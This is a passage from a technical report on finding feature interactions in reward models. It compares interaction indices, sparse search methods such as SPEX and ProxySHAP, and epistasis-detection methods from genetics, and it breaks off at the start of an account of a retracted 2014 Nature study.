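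Three other indices come from attempts to explain the score with a limited set of terms. To compare them, let $m(T)$ be the part of the score that appears only when all the features in $T$ are present, measured from the baseline:

$$m(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

Every index for a pair is a weighted sum of $m(T)$ over the sets $T$ that contain the pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) collects the general formulas, which reduce to the weights below when the explanation includes no sets larger than pairs. The last column gives each index's value for a reward model that adds 1 point only when an answer has four particular features.

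| Index | How it treats the other features | Weight on a set of $t$ features | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Averages the contrast, with equal weight on each number of other features | $1/(t-1)$ | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf interaction | Averages the contrast, with equal weight on each combination | $1/2^{t-2}$ | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Divides each larger interaction equally among its pairs | $2/[t(t-1)]$ | 0.17 |
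| Faith-Shap | Finds the best-fitting sum of single and pair terms, with most weight on versions that have very few or nearly all features | $6/[t(t+1)]$ | 0.30 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Finds the best-fitting sum of single and pair terms, with equal weight on every version | $1/2^{t-2}$ | 0.25 |

No pair of features has an effect by itself in this model, yet all five indices give every pair a positive score, and the scores differ by a factor of two. In the $0.4ab$ example, all five give the pair 1.6. But Shapley-Taylor and both Faith indices also give each single feature −0.8, so that the terms add up to the difference in reward between the answer and the baseline. These −0.8 values are coefficients from the 0/1 coding, not main effects.

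A third feature can also make these scores cancel. For a reward of $0.4abc$, the contrast between $a$ and $b$ is +1.6 when $c$ is present and −1.6 when it's absent, so the Shapley and Banzhaf scores of every pair are zero. Partial dependence on any pair is flat too. Friedman and Popescu also have a version of $H$ that measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together, which equals 1 for each of the three features.

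### How the baseline changes the result

The choice of baseline determines what it means for a feature to be "absent", and can make an interaction look like a main effect. The table shows scores for the same confident answer with a citation, under the same $0.4ab$ reward.

| Baseline | Shapley value of tone | Shapley value of citation | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant, no citation | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
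| Hesitant, citation | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident, no citation | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average over all four kinds of answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An auditor whose baseline is a hesitant answer with a citation would report a bias towards confidence and no interaction. The average baseline gives only a quarter of 1.6 because the two features interact only when both differ from the baseline. Using the average baseline also makes the result depend on feature frequencies again. If 80% of answers had citations, the pair interaction for this answer would be 0.16.

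With the average baseline, each feature gets +0.2 in answers that have both features or neither, and −0.2 in answers that have exactly one. Its signed average is zero, and its average absolute value is 0.2. Many published charts rank features by this absolute average, so a pure interaction would show up in them. But readers would misread it, because a reward of $0.2a+0.2b$ gives the same signed and absolute averages over all answers. To distinguish the two rewards, the auditor has to look at confident answers alone. In those answers, tone always gets +0.2 under the additive reward, but gets +0.2 in half and −0.2 in the other half under the interaction.

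Even a correct pair score leaves the pattern ambiguous because, as Oh points out, opposite kinds of logic can produce the same value. Suppose one reward model gives a bonus of 1 for having at least one of two features, and another gives it only for having both. With the average baseline, the pair score is −0.25 for an answer with both features in the "at least one" model, and also −0.25 for an answer with one feature in the "both" model. The auditor has to look at the four underlying scores to tell these patterns apart. The indices still did well at finding the right pairs in Oh's tests on fitted models with known interactions, with precision between 0.91 and 0.95.

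Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. Absent features can be filled in from their overall distribution or from their distribution given the remaining features, and the two approaches give the same result only if the features are independent. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

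For text, the choice of replacement words can greatly affect the scores. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, analysed a classifier that labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One common method measures the contribution of "plot" by swapping in other plausible words. With "brief" in place of "confusing", the classifier's probability of a negative review was 3% when the first word was "plot" and 51% when it was "practice". This comparison makes "plot" look strongly positive, but much of the gap comes from "practice".

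### Searching among hundreds of words

With ten features, an auditor can score all 1,024 versions and compute every index exactly. If the features are the words of a 300-word answer, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Sparse methods can still find the strong interactions if there are only a few of them.

SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, replaces a chosen set of words with a placeholder, records the model's output, and repeats this with thousands of different sets. It then looks for the large coefficients $w_S$ in the output's Fourier expansion, which writes the output as a weighted sum of products.

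SPEX deliberately uses aliasing to avoid testing every product. In the badly chosen four-version design for tone, citations and lists, the apparent coefficient of lists was $w_{list}+w_{ab}$. In the four versions that the design left out, a list is present exactly when $ab=-1$, and the same calculation gives $w_{list}-w_{ab}$. The result comes from lists if it keeps its sign and from the interaction if its sign flips.

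SPEX does this on a large scale:

1. It picks the sets of hidden words so that all the coefficients fall into 256 groups, and measures only the total of each group. It uses three different groupings.
2. It repeats the measurements after switching some words from hidden to visible and vice versa. If a group contains a single large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words involved. An error-correcting code, the technique that recovers messages sent over a noisy line, makes this step robust to the small coefficients in the group.
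3. It subtracts the coefficients found so far, which may leave other groups with only one large coefficient, and tries again.

Kang and colleagues hid 10,000 new random sets of words and measured how much of the variance in the model's output the recovered terms explained. The last column shows the best result for a method that weights each input separately, without interactions.

| Task | Inputs | Queries per text | Variance explained by SPEX | Without interactions |
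|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 93% | 68% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 76% | 62% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 71% | 59% |
| Questions that combine several articles | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 63% | 53% |
| Questions that need counting or sorting | 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 48% | 44% |

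Interactions matter in these models. The number of queries SPEX needs hardly grows with the length of the text. On the short reviews, a method that fits every pair of words explained 90%, nearly as much as SPEX, but it required too much computation for the longer ones.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. It hides random sets of words and trains a proxy for the model to predict the output from the list of visible words. The proxy is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which takes little compute to run. An exact formula turns the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough to match the full set. For a 300-word text, the paper's tests would use between 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

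### Can fitted trees find a pure interaction?

A decision tree grows greedily, choosing at each step the split that most improves its predictions right away. In the balanced $0.4ab$ example, splitting the data by tone gives two halves with the same average score, so it doesn't improve the predictions, and neither does splitting by citations. Random noise therefore determines whether the tree splits on one of these features or on an irrelevant one. If it does split on tone, a further split on citations explains the whole effect.

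With ten features, a split chosen by noise has about a one in five chance of using one of the two interacting features. With 300 features, the chance is one in 150. Butler and colleagues fit between 500 and 5,000 trees, many with several levels, so there are many chances to find a pair. A pure interaction of order three needs two splits in a row to land on its features by chance, which happens about once in 15,000 attempts with 300 features.

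Butler and colleagues chose trees because they found that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, they took the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. A pure interaction doesn't follow this pattern because it has no smaller effects. The team acknowledges that the trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random interactions of five features each and no smaller effects.

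The pattern may also hold less well for reward models than for film-review classifiers, because developers often correct reward models for the average effects of length and style.

Random masking that hides each word with probability one half makes the problem worse, because it creates the balanced distribution in which the main effects of a $0.4ab$ bias vanish. An auditor could instead hide only 20% of the words, which would give tone a main effect of 0.48 if one word carried the tone. Using two rates would be safer still, because an interaction that cancels at one rate usually shows up at another.

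*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a newer estimator that can account for interactions the greedy splits miss. It computes the indices directly from a proxy. With a tree proxy, a pair of features scores exactly zero unless both appear on the same path through some tree, so a missed interaction also scores zero. But ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in the proxy's errors, which would include the missed one. The researchers recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, because its noise grows quickly with the number of features and the order of the interaction. A hand-written list of named features would usually be short enough for the correction.

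They also tried a linear proxy with a separate term for every pair. It doesn't depend on lucky splits and sometimes beat the trees, but it is impractical with many features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a leading regression-based estimator, often by orders of magnitude. The benchmark provides little evidence about pure interactions, though. For example, its synthetic tests use random bonuses for having a complete set of features, which normally create main effects too.

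Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, replace the trees with a tensor network, a compressed representation of the coefficients of all possible products. They also prove that if the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the model for every set of features, its Shapley interaction for a pair is off by at most $4\varepsilon$. If the proxy is within 0.1, for example, its estimate of a true interaction of 1.6 will be between 1.2 and 2.0. But nobody can check every set when there are many features, and a good fit on average is a much weaker guarantee. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 when words are hidden, a $0.4ab$ bias accounts for 4% of the variance, so a proxy could explain 95% of the variance and miss the bias completely.

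SPEX is the better choice for finding pure interactions among hundreds of words, because it assumes that few coefficients are large but not that a large interaction comes with large effects from subsets of its words. For a few dozen named features, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting all products of the features, up to a chosen order, in a single regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.

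### From words in one answer to a general bias

SPEX and ProxySPEX explain one text at a time. A strong interaction between "clearly" and the name of a journal in one answer might reflect a general preference for confident answers with citations, or something peculiar to that sentence. Running SPEX on 200 answers of 300 words would take about 7 million queries, and someone would still have to work out what the interacting words have in common.

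An example from Kang and colleagues shows how uncertain this step is. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The researchers take this as a sign that the model had memorised the original puzzle. That is plausible, but Llama 3.2 3B failed about as often, and SPEX found different interactions in it. When the researchers deleted the puzzle's last sentence, which SPEX had linked to Llama's errors, Llama's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. An interaction score needs a test like this before it counts as evidence. For a reward model, the natural follow-up is a four-version contrast on new answers.

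Masking half the words also leaves a reward model scoring fragments unlike anything in its training data. Two words may then seem to interact only because the sentence is ungrammatical unless both are there. The H-statistic has a milder form of this problem. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that partial dependence can require predictions for unrealistic combinations of features.

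Agreement with human judgement is only weak evidence for SPEX. On the questions that combine several articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations list the sentences without recording how they combine. It also points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

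Oprea and Bâra applied SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, to a reward model in their analysis of the word "alcohol". But SHAP gives each word a separate value, so it can't attribute a difference in score to a particular combination of words. The SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments used sentiment classifiers, question-answering models and models that match or describe images, not reward models. A reward model is technically easier to analyze this way than a chatbot, because it already returns a single number. For a chatbot, Kang and colleagues had to construct a number from the probability of its original answer.

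An auditor can also avoid masking by using named features as the inputs. A language model writes versions with and without each feature, so the reward model scores complete, fluent answers. With ten features, the 128-version fractional design gives enough scores to estimate the Banzhaf index of all 45 pairs, as long as interactions among three or more features are negligible. Most of the work is then in rewriting the answers instead of querying the reward model, and rewriting can introduce unintended changes.

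## Search methods from genetics and how well they work

An auditor who has only a fixed set of human preference labels can't rewrite the answers and collect new labels. Geneticists nearly always face a similar limit. They can't change a patient's DNA to see what happens to the disease, so they compare patients' DNA with that of healthy people.

Geneticists search among variants, which are places in the DNA where people differ, usually by a single letter. If a variant comes in two versions, A and a, a person inherits two copies and can be AA, Aa or aa. A study may cover hundreds of thousands of variants, and the outcome is often whether someone has the disease. Most variants have small effects, which together explain much less of the risk than twin and family studies suggest is inherited. Interactions between variants are one possible explanation for the gap, and geneticists have written many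 programs to look for them. Russ, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the detection ability of a range of epistasis detection methods*, counted 105 methods published between 2010 and 2020, of which 59 were still available to download.

### A disease that no single variant predicts

In 2002, Culverhouse and co-authors worked out how strongly variants without main effects can influence a disease. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* (Setsirichok, Tienboon and colleagues, 2013) reproduces one of the 2002 models. Let $K$ be the share of the population with the disease, and suppose that both versions of each variant are equally common. Then a quarter of people are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, and BB, Bb and bb occur in the same proportions. The table gives the disease risk for each combination.

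| | BB (1/4) | Bb (1/2) | bb (1/4) | Risk, ignoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AA (1/4)** | 0 | 0 | 4K | K |
| **Aa (1/2)** | 0 | 2K | 0 | K |
| **aa (1/4)** | 4K | 0 | 0 | K |
| **Risk, ignoring A** | K | K | K | K |

People with AA get the disease only if they are also bb, so their overall risk is $\tfrac14\times 4K=K$. For people with Aa it is $\tfrac12\times 2K=K$. The average risk is $K$ in every row and column, so neither variant alone helps predict the disease.

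The pattern is obvious when we look at both variants together in the patients. A quarter of them are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, as in the general population. But every AA patient is bb and every aa patient is BB, whereas the two variants are almost unrelated among healthy people if the disease is rare. As with the $0.4ab$ reward, the cancellation depends on frequencies. If the frequency of b falls slightly, to 40%, the risk is $0.64K$ for AA and $1.44K$ for aa.

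### Pure, impure, strict and nested interactions

To test a search method, geneticists need artificial data with a known interaction in it. Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues (2012), in *GAMETES*, present a program that generates such interactions at random, along with a vocabulary for how well hidden they are. An interaction is impure, as opposed to pure, if at least one of its variants has a main effect. It is nested if some smaller group of its variants also interact, and strict if no smaller group does. With balanced, independent features, reward models can have all four kinds:

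| Reward | Type | What a search could find first |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4abc$ | Pure and strict | Nothing |
| $0.4ab+0.4abc$ | Pure and nested | The pair $ab$ |
| $0.3a+0.4abc$ | Impure and strict | The feature $a$ |
| $0.3a+0.4ab+0.4abc$ | Impure and nested | The feature $a$ or the pair $ab$ |

Only the first row is a strict interaction, where no smaller subset of the variants has any effect. Urbanowicz and colleagues treat it as the worst case because a search gets no signal until it tests all the variants together. GAMETES generates only this kind of interaction. In a table for two variants, every row and column must average to $K$, so four suitably placed entries determine the other five.

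These constraints also limit how strong a pure interaction can be. Geneticists measure strength by heritability, the share of the variation in the outcome that the variants explain. Urbanowicz and colleagues report that a pure pair can explain all of the variation only if the rarer version of each variant has a frequency of 50% or about 29%. At these frequencies, each variant's three genotypes can be grouped so that they divide people into equal halves. At 50%, half of people have one copy of each version, and at about 29%, half have at least one copy of the rarer version.

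Yes-or-no features follow the same rule. A pure interaction between two of them can completely determine a yes-or-no outcome if each is present half the time. If each is present only 10% of the time, the interaction can explain at most 11% of the variation. (Reward scores aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, so this limit applies to human labels but not to the scores.)

Strong pure interactions among many variants are possible but unusual. In tests with GAMETES where all variant frequencies were 50%, every random two-variant model could reach a heritability of 0.1, but only 24% of the three-variant models and none of the 100,000 five-variant models could.

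Two interactions of equal strength can also differ in how hard they are to find. Urbanowicz, Granizo-Mackenzie and colleagues (2014), in *A classification and characterization of two-locus, pure, strict, epistatic models*, sorted over two million random pair models by the shape of their risk tables. They found 33 shapes, and the shape helped predict an index of how easy a model is to detect. Auditors have an easier task in this respect, because two yes-or-no features allow only one pure pattern, the checkerboard, and its mirror image.

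### Testing every pair

BOOST (Boolean operation-based screening and testing) checks all pairs of variants. For each pair, it counts the patients and healthy people with each of the nine genotype combinations. It then tests whether a model with separate effects for the two variants fits the counts as well as a model with a separate risk for each combination. The second model has four more parameters. Duroux, Melograna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage* that this is the main difference from ordinary regression with a product term, which adds only one.

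With two yes-or-no features, there are four combinations instead of nine, so BOOST amounts to a logistic regression with a product term. For preference data, the equivalent is the regression on $a_1b_1-a_2b_2$ described earlier, repeated for each pair of features.

Medical researchers often match each patient with a healthy person of the same age or from the same town. In a preference pair, the chosen answer corresponds to the patient, the rejected answer to the healthy person, and the prompt to the shared age or town. An auditor could also ignore the pairing and compare all chosen answers with all rejected ones, but this would lose some information. Under the $0.4ab$ bias, answers with both a confident tone and a citation, or with neither, would make up 59.5% of the chosen answers and 40.5% of the rejected ones, while each feature would appear in half of the answers in both groups.

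Multifactor dimensionality reduction (MDR) also tries every combination, but it judges them by how well they predict the outcome:

1. Set aside part of the data, typically a tenth.
2. For a given pair of variants, label each genotype combination "high risk" if it contains more patients than healthy people in the remaining data, and "low risk" otherwise.
3. Use these labels to predict who has the disease. Do the same for every other pair and keep the most accurate one.
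4. Test the winner on the data set aside, then repeat the procedure with a different tenth.
5. Report the pair that wins most often. If there is a tie, choose the one with the better accuracy on the data set aside.

For the $0.4ab$ bias, MDR would put confident answers with citations and hesitant answers without them in the "high" group. If an auditor predicted that people choose the answer from that group, and guessed when both or neither belonged to it, the predictions would be right 59.5% of the time. The auditor should keep all answers to the same prompt in the same tenth of the data, so that the test uses new prompts. A variant called QMDR handles numerical outcomes such as reward scores by comparing averages instead of counting patients.

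Two features can predict well together without interacting, because each may have its own main effect. Duroux and colleagues ran a relative of MDR on simulated data with and without an adjustment for main effects. With the adjustment, the method found two of the four true two-way interactions. Without the adjustment, it found neither of those two, and instead found two pairs from a three-way interaction, both containing a variant with a main effect.

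A strong interaction can also hide a weaker one. Setsirichok and colleagues simulated a disease with two independent causes, each a pure interaction. When one cause produced three times as many cases as the other, MDR missed some of the variants involved in the rarer cause because adding them barely improved its predictions. Preference data may well contain several biases of different sizes, so an auditor who finds one should account for it and search again.

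The same experiment included random forests, which combine many decision trees grown on random subsets of the variants. They found most of the relevant variants when there were 20 variants in total, but far fewer when there were 1,000. This fits the earlier argument about greedy trees.

### Relief, BEAM and MAPIT

Other methods try to narrow down the candidates before testing combinations.

For each person, a Relief-type filter finds similar people, some with the same outcome and some with the opposite outcome. A variant gains points if it differs between the person and those with the opposite outcome, and loses points if it differs between the person and those with the same outcome.

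This method can detect a pure interaction because it compares answers that are close to each other. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether tone and citations match. If we compared answers at random, tone would differ in half of the comparisons whether or not the outcomes were the same, so its points would cancel. But the closest answers with the same outcome usually agree on both features, while the closest answers with the opposite outcome must differ in exactly one. Both features therefore gain points. The advantage shrinks as irrelevant features are added, because they increasingly determine which answers count as close.

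The two answers in a counterfactual pair are ideal neighbours for Relief. For reward scores, the natural version of Relief on these pairs is the average absolute change in score, discussed earlier. This measure picks up main effects as well as interactions, so it lists influential features without showing which of them interact.

BEAM (Bayesian epistasis association mapping) sorts genetic variants into three groups: those unrelated to the disease, those that affect it separately and those that affect it jointly. It starts with a provisional sorting and repeatedly proposes random changes. It tends to accept changes that make the data more probable, but sometimes accepts others to avoid getting stuck on a poor sorting. Variants that are often in the joint group become candidates for a formal test. For preference data, the same procedure would sort the features of chosen and rejected answers.

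The random changes have the same problem as greedy trees, because moving tone into the joint group improves nothing until citations are there too. In *Epistatic Module Detection for Case-Control Studies*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2009) tested BEAM on simulated pairs in which only one variant had a main effect. BEAM rarely found both variants when there was one such pair among 1,000 variants, and never when there were two pairs. Their own method, epiMODE, allows several separate groups of interacting variants and did much better. But they explain that it tends to pick up variants with main effects first and then their partners, so this test doesn't show how well it would do if neither variant had a main effect.

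The marginal epistasis test, or MAPIT, avoids looking for the partner at all. Crawford, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies*, ask of each variant whether it interacts with *anything*. (In spite of its name, it is not a marginal analysis of the kind that misses interactions.) For variant $k$, the model of the outcome is

$$y=\mu+\beta_kx_k+\sum_{l\neq k}\beta_lx_l+\sum_{l\neq k}\alpha_l\,x_kx_l+\varepsilon.$$

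The last sum contains the products of variant $k$ with all the others. A few thousand people provide too little data to estimate thousands of coefficients $\alpha_l$ individually. Crawford and colleagues instead assume that the coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero, estimate its variance and test whether that variance is zero. Positive and negative interactions can't cancel in this test, just as they can't in the spread of score changes. The method tests each variant rather than each pair, so a study of 1,000 variants needs 1,000 tests instead of 499,500.

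The estimate relies on similarity between people, or between answers when auditing a reward model. If tone interacts with something, two answers that are alike in their other features should get similar extra scores when they share a tone, and opposite extra scores when they don't. An auditor can apply MAPIT directly to reward scores after subtracting each prompt's average score. For preference labels, the auditor would need a version for yes-or-no outcomes, which already exists for disease studies.

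Crawford and colleagues tested MAPIT's power on real DNA from about 3,000 people, with simulated traits and about 6,000 variants. Ten "hub" variants interacted with 10 to 100 partners. Each hub's interactions accounted for about 1.2% of the variation in the trait, and MAPIT detected about 30% of the hubs at the 5% significance level. It detected about 15% of partners whose interactions accounted for 0.6%. These results are modest, since roughly 300 of the 6,000 variants would pass at the 5% level by chance.

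The power to detect a hub didn't depend on how many partners it had. Testing every pair worked better when there were a few large interactions, and MAPIT worked better when there were many small ones. MAPIT is therefore better suited to a reward model that treats confident answers slightly differently in dozens of contexts than to one with a single strong bias towards confident answers with citations.

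Stamp, DenAdel and colleagues extend MAPIT to several traits at once in *Leveraging the genetic correlation between traits improves the detection of epistasis* (2023). This helps when the same interactions affect all the traits. An auditor could try this method on several reward models trained on similar data.

### Why screening for main effects fails

A common shortcut is to test single variants first and then look for interactions only among the best of them. Tang and colleagues describe a version that keeps the top 10% of variants. If 1,000 variants include a pure pair, its members are no more likely to survive than irrelevant ones, and the chance that both do is about 1%. A more lenient screen, which keeps every pair with at least one surviving member, raises the chance to 19% but requires testing 19% of all pairs. For pure interactions, both screens are therefore no better than testing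 the same number of pairs at random.

The shortcut can fail even when every interacting variant has a main effect. Crawford and colleagues ran simulations in which main effects made up 80% of the total genetic contribution. They tested all pairs among the 100 variants with the strongest main effects, then all pairs among the 100 variants that MAPIT ranked highest. The MAPIT list yielded more of the true interacting pairs. Main effects and interactions were independent in these simulations, so a variant with a large main effect was no more likely to interact with others.

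In data on gene expression from 462 people, the pairs among MAPIT's top 2,500 variants included nearly as many significant interactions as a test of every nearby pair, which found 7,361. (Significance doesn't prove that any of these interactions are real.)

*Interaction models matter* (2024) considers whether mathematics could justify searching for larger interactions only where smaller ones exist. Data from rats contradicted simple rules for narrowing the search this way. Some variants with main effects did not interact with each other, and some interacted with a variant that had no main effect.

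Hierarchical lasso also misses pure interactions, although it fits all the terms at once. The lasso is a regression that penalises the size of its coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. The hierarchical version allows a product such as $ab$ only if $a$ and $b$ both have nonzero coefficients of their own, or, under a weaker rule, if at least one does. This restriction makes results easier to interpret and greatly reduces the number of candidates, but it assumes that pure interactions don't occur.

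Suppose the rule is that the coefficient of $ab$ can't be larger than that of either $a$ or $b$, and we fit it to the $0.4ab$ reward on balanced data. Even without a penalty, the best fit minimises

$$(0.4-\gamma)^2+\alpha^2+\beta^2\quad\text{with}\quad|\gamma|\le|\alpha|\ \text{and}\ |\gamma|\le|\beta|,$$

which gives all three terms a coefficient of about 0.13 in size. The regression recovers a third of the interaction and invents two main effects. A moderate penalty would then remove all three.

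### How often the methods succeed

Russ and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 12 programs and 1,560 simulated datasets. They simulated pure interactions with GAMETES and impure ones with EpiGEN. Each dataset had about 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people. The pure interactions had heritabilities of 0.02, 0.01 or 0.005, and the rarer version of each variant had a frequency of 40%. A program counted as successful if it ranked the true interaction in its top 50.

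BOOST was the best at finding pure pairs among 2,500 variants. It found all of them at a heritability of 0.02, 71.7% at 0.01 and 18.3% at 0.005. Overall, it ranked the true pair first among more than three million possible pairs in 53.9% of datasets, and it took about 13 seconds per dataset. The runner-up, GSS, took over 46 hours.

The $0.4ab$ bias would explain about 7% of the variance in preference labels if all four kinds of answer were equally common. Interactions that explain 2%, 1% and 0.5% would have coefficients of about 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10. BOOST's success therefore falls steeply when the coefficient halves from about 0.20 to 0.10.

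| Interaction | Variants in the dataset | Most often in the top 50 | Most often ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pair | 2,500 | BOOST, 63.3% | BOOST, 53.9% |
| Impure pair | 500 | epiACO, 65.5% | MDR, 32.0% |
| Pure triple | 500 | W-test, 21.1% | W-test, 17.2% |
| Impure triple | 100 | W-test, 56.7% | AntEpiSeeker, 40.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the datasets with impure interactions had fewer variants to search and the interactions differed in strength. The change in which methods did best is more informative. EpiACO and AntEpiSeeker sample combinations and return to the variants that did well, like ants following scent left on promising paths. Both methods did well with impure interactions, where a single variant can look promising, but neither was among the five best for pure pairs. The W-test, which compares how often each genotype combination occurs in patients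 and in healthy people, doesn't need any single variant to look promising.

MDR found between 54.2% and 90.9% of four types of impure pair, but none of a fifth type, in which only people with two copies of the rarer version of *both* variants are at risk. Few people have that combination, and chance differences in the other eight combinations hide its effect. A reward model's bias could similarly affect only answers with two uncommon features.

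Using several programs together hardly helped in this comparison, because the best program for each type of interaction found almost all the interactions of that type that any other program found.

In *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes*, Listopad, Renjith and Peng (2026) compared six methods on 56 simulated datasets with numerical outcomes, which are closer to reward scores than yes-or-no outcomes are. They then converted the outcomes to yes or no so that they could also test BOOST and MDR. REMMA, a regression method that allows for relatedness between people, had the highest overall detection rate, at 55%.

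The best method depended on the type of interaction. Ordinary regression with a product term found every interaction that required both variants to be present, but only 41% of those that required exactly one (the checkerboard pattern). REMMA found 62% of the checkerboard interactions, and MDR found 66% or 72%, depending on the cutoff the researchers chose between yes and no. BOOST found only 22% of all interactions.

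Most methods also reported many false pairs. On the datasets where regression did best, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed pairs and false pairs, was about 0.01. A method that found every true pair would get that score if it also reported roughly 200 false pairs for each true one. BOOST reported far fewer false pairs, and the true pairs it found were usually at or near the top of its list.

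Listopad and colleagues report that most methods did better on "pure" datasets, by which they mean datasets with no main effects added on top of the interaction. The interaction itself can still create main effects. If a trait is higher only in people who carry both variants, carriers of either one will have a higher average. The result shows that separate main effects make an interaction harder to detect, which is plausible. It doesn't show that interactions without any main effects are easy to find, so it doesn't contradict the results above.

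Duroux and colleagues ran ten methods in 34 different configurations on data from 66,280 people, about half of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. No pair appeared in more than 13 of the 34 results. In their simulated data, a method based on gradient-boosted trees recovered 40% of the true interactions, while the other methods each recovered about 13%. That is encouraging for tree methods, but most of the simulated interactions also produced main effects.

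### Larger combinations

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with their order:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion |

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to testing pairs. Listopad and colleagues timed a fast regression program on 100,000 variants in 1,000 people, which is more variants than any auditor has features, and it tested the roughly five billion pairs in under eight minutes.

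An algorithm can find an interacting pair without testing every pair separately. If features and outcomes are coded as −1 and +1, and the outcome $y$ tends to equal $x_ix_j$, then $yx_i$ tends to equal $x_j$. The task is then to find a column in the table of $yx_i$ values that correlates with a column in the table of $x_j$ values. In 2012, Gregory Valiant published an algorithm that adds columns together in groups, compares the groups by fast matrix multiplication, and searches only inside the groups that match. Its running time grows roughly as the number of features to the power of 1.62 instead of 2. This speedup matters for millions of genetic variants but hardly for a hundred features of an answer.

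Strict interactions of higher order are much harder to find. Computer scientists study this problem as noisy sparse parity. Each example has $d$ random features, each −1 or +1, and the outcome is the product of $k$ of them, with some fraction of the outcomes flipped. The task is to identify those $k$ features. A guess that contains all but one of them predicts the outcome no better than a completely wrong guess, so a search can't improve its answer step by step.

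Without noise, the problem is easy for any $k$. Recoded as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation, and slightly more than $d$ examples are usually enough to solve for the hidden set by elimination. But elimination works by adding equations together, which also accumulates their errors. If 10% of the outcomes are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is correct with a probability of

$$\tfrac12\big(1+0.8^{50}\big)\approx 50.0007\%,$$

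which is practically a coin toss.

Methods that use the data only through averages, such as regression and decision trees, provably need either a huge number of averages or extremely precise ones as the number of possible feature sets grows. Human labels are noisy, so a strict interaction of four or five features in preference data could easily go undetected.

### Where reward models differ from genomes

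Most genetic variants are nearly independent unless they are close together on the same chromosome. GAMETES assumes independence, and Duroux and colleagues discarded strongly correlated pairs. They also discarded pairs within a region of chromosome 6 where it is hard to tell main effects from interactions. Features of answers, by contrast, are widely correlated, since long answers tend to have more headings, lists and citations. An auditor who discarded correlated pairs would lose many of the most plausible candidates for bias.

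Geneticists also get their list of variants from the genome and can measure them accurately. Auditors have to write their own list of features, and the score for a feature such as "confident tone" depends on who or what rates it. Testing every pair of 100 features is easy, so most auditors don't need methods for narrowing down hundreds of thousands of candidates. The main risk for auditors is leaving the feature that matters off the list. Even in genetics, Duroux and colleagues found that how they selected variants and assigned them to genes affected the final results more than the choice of search method did.

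Pure interactions may also be more common in reward models than in biology. Urbanowicz and colleagues think strict interactions are unlikely to arise often by chance in biology. In reward models, correcting average effects can leave pure interactions behind, as in the earlier example of tone.

The biggest difference from genetics is that an auditor can intervene, changing one feature at a time. In the study by Russ and colleagues, the pure interaction explained at most 2% of the variation in the disease, and the rest was effectively noise for the search. Reward scores have no such noise.

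Rewriting an answer to change one feature at a time makes even the parity problem easy. Suppose a reward model adds $0.4abc$ to the score, and the three features are hidden among 1,000. A search through existing data would have to consider 166 million triples. With perfect rewrites, the auditor can take one answer and switch each feature in turn. Switching $a$, $b$ or $c$ changes the score by 0.8, and switching any other feature changes nothing, so 1,001 scores are enough. If some features also have main effects, the auditor can repeat the procedure on other answers and look for features whose effect varies. In practice, nobody can rewrite an answer in 1,000 perfectly separate ways. Human labels are also too noisy and expensive for this approach, so the statistical search methods remain useful for them.

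## How false interactions arise

Any search for interactions in human labels will produce false positives. Some arise by chance because the search runs many tests, and these usually disappear in new data. Others reappear every time because something other than an interaction reliably produces the same pattern. The best-known example in genetics was replicated in two other datasets before anyone found the real cause.

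### A retracted study of gene activity

In February 2014, Gibran Hemani and 13 co-authors reported in *Nature* that many pairs of common genetic variants jointly influence how active human genes are. They measured the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people and found 501 significant pairs. Thirty of these, affecting 19 genes, met a strict threshold for replication in two other groups of people.

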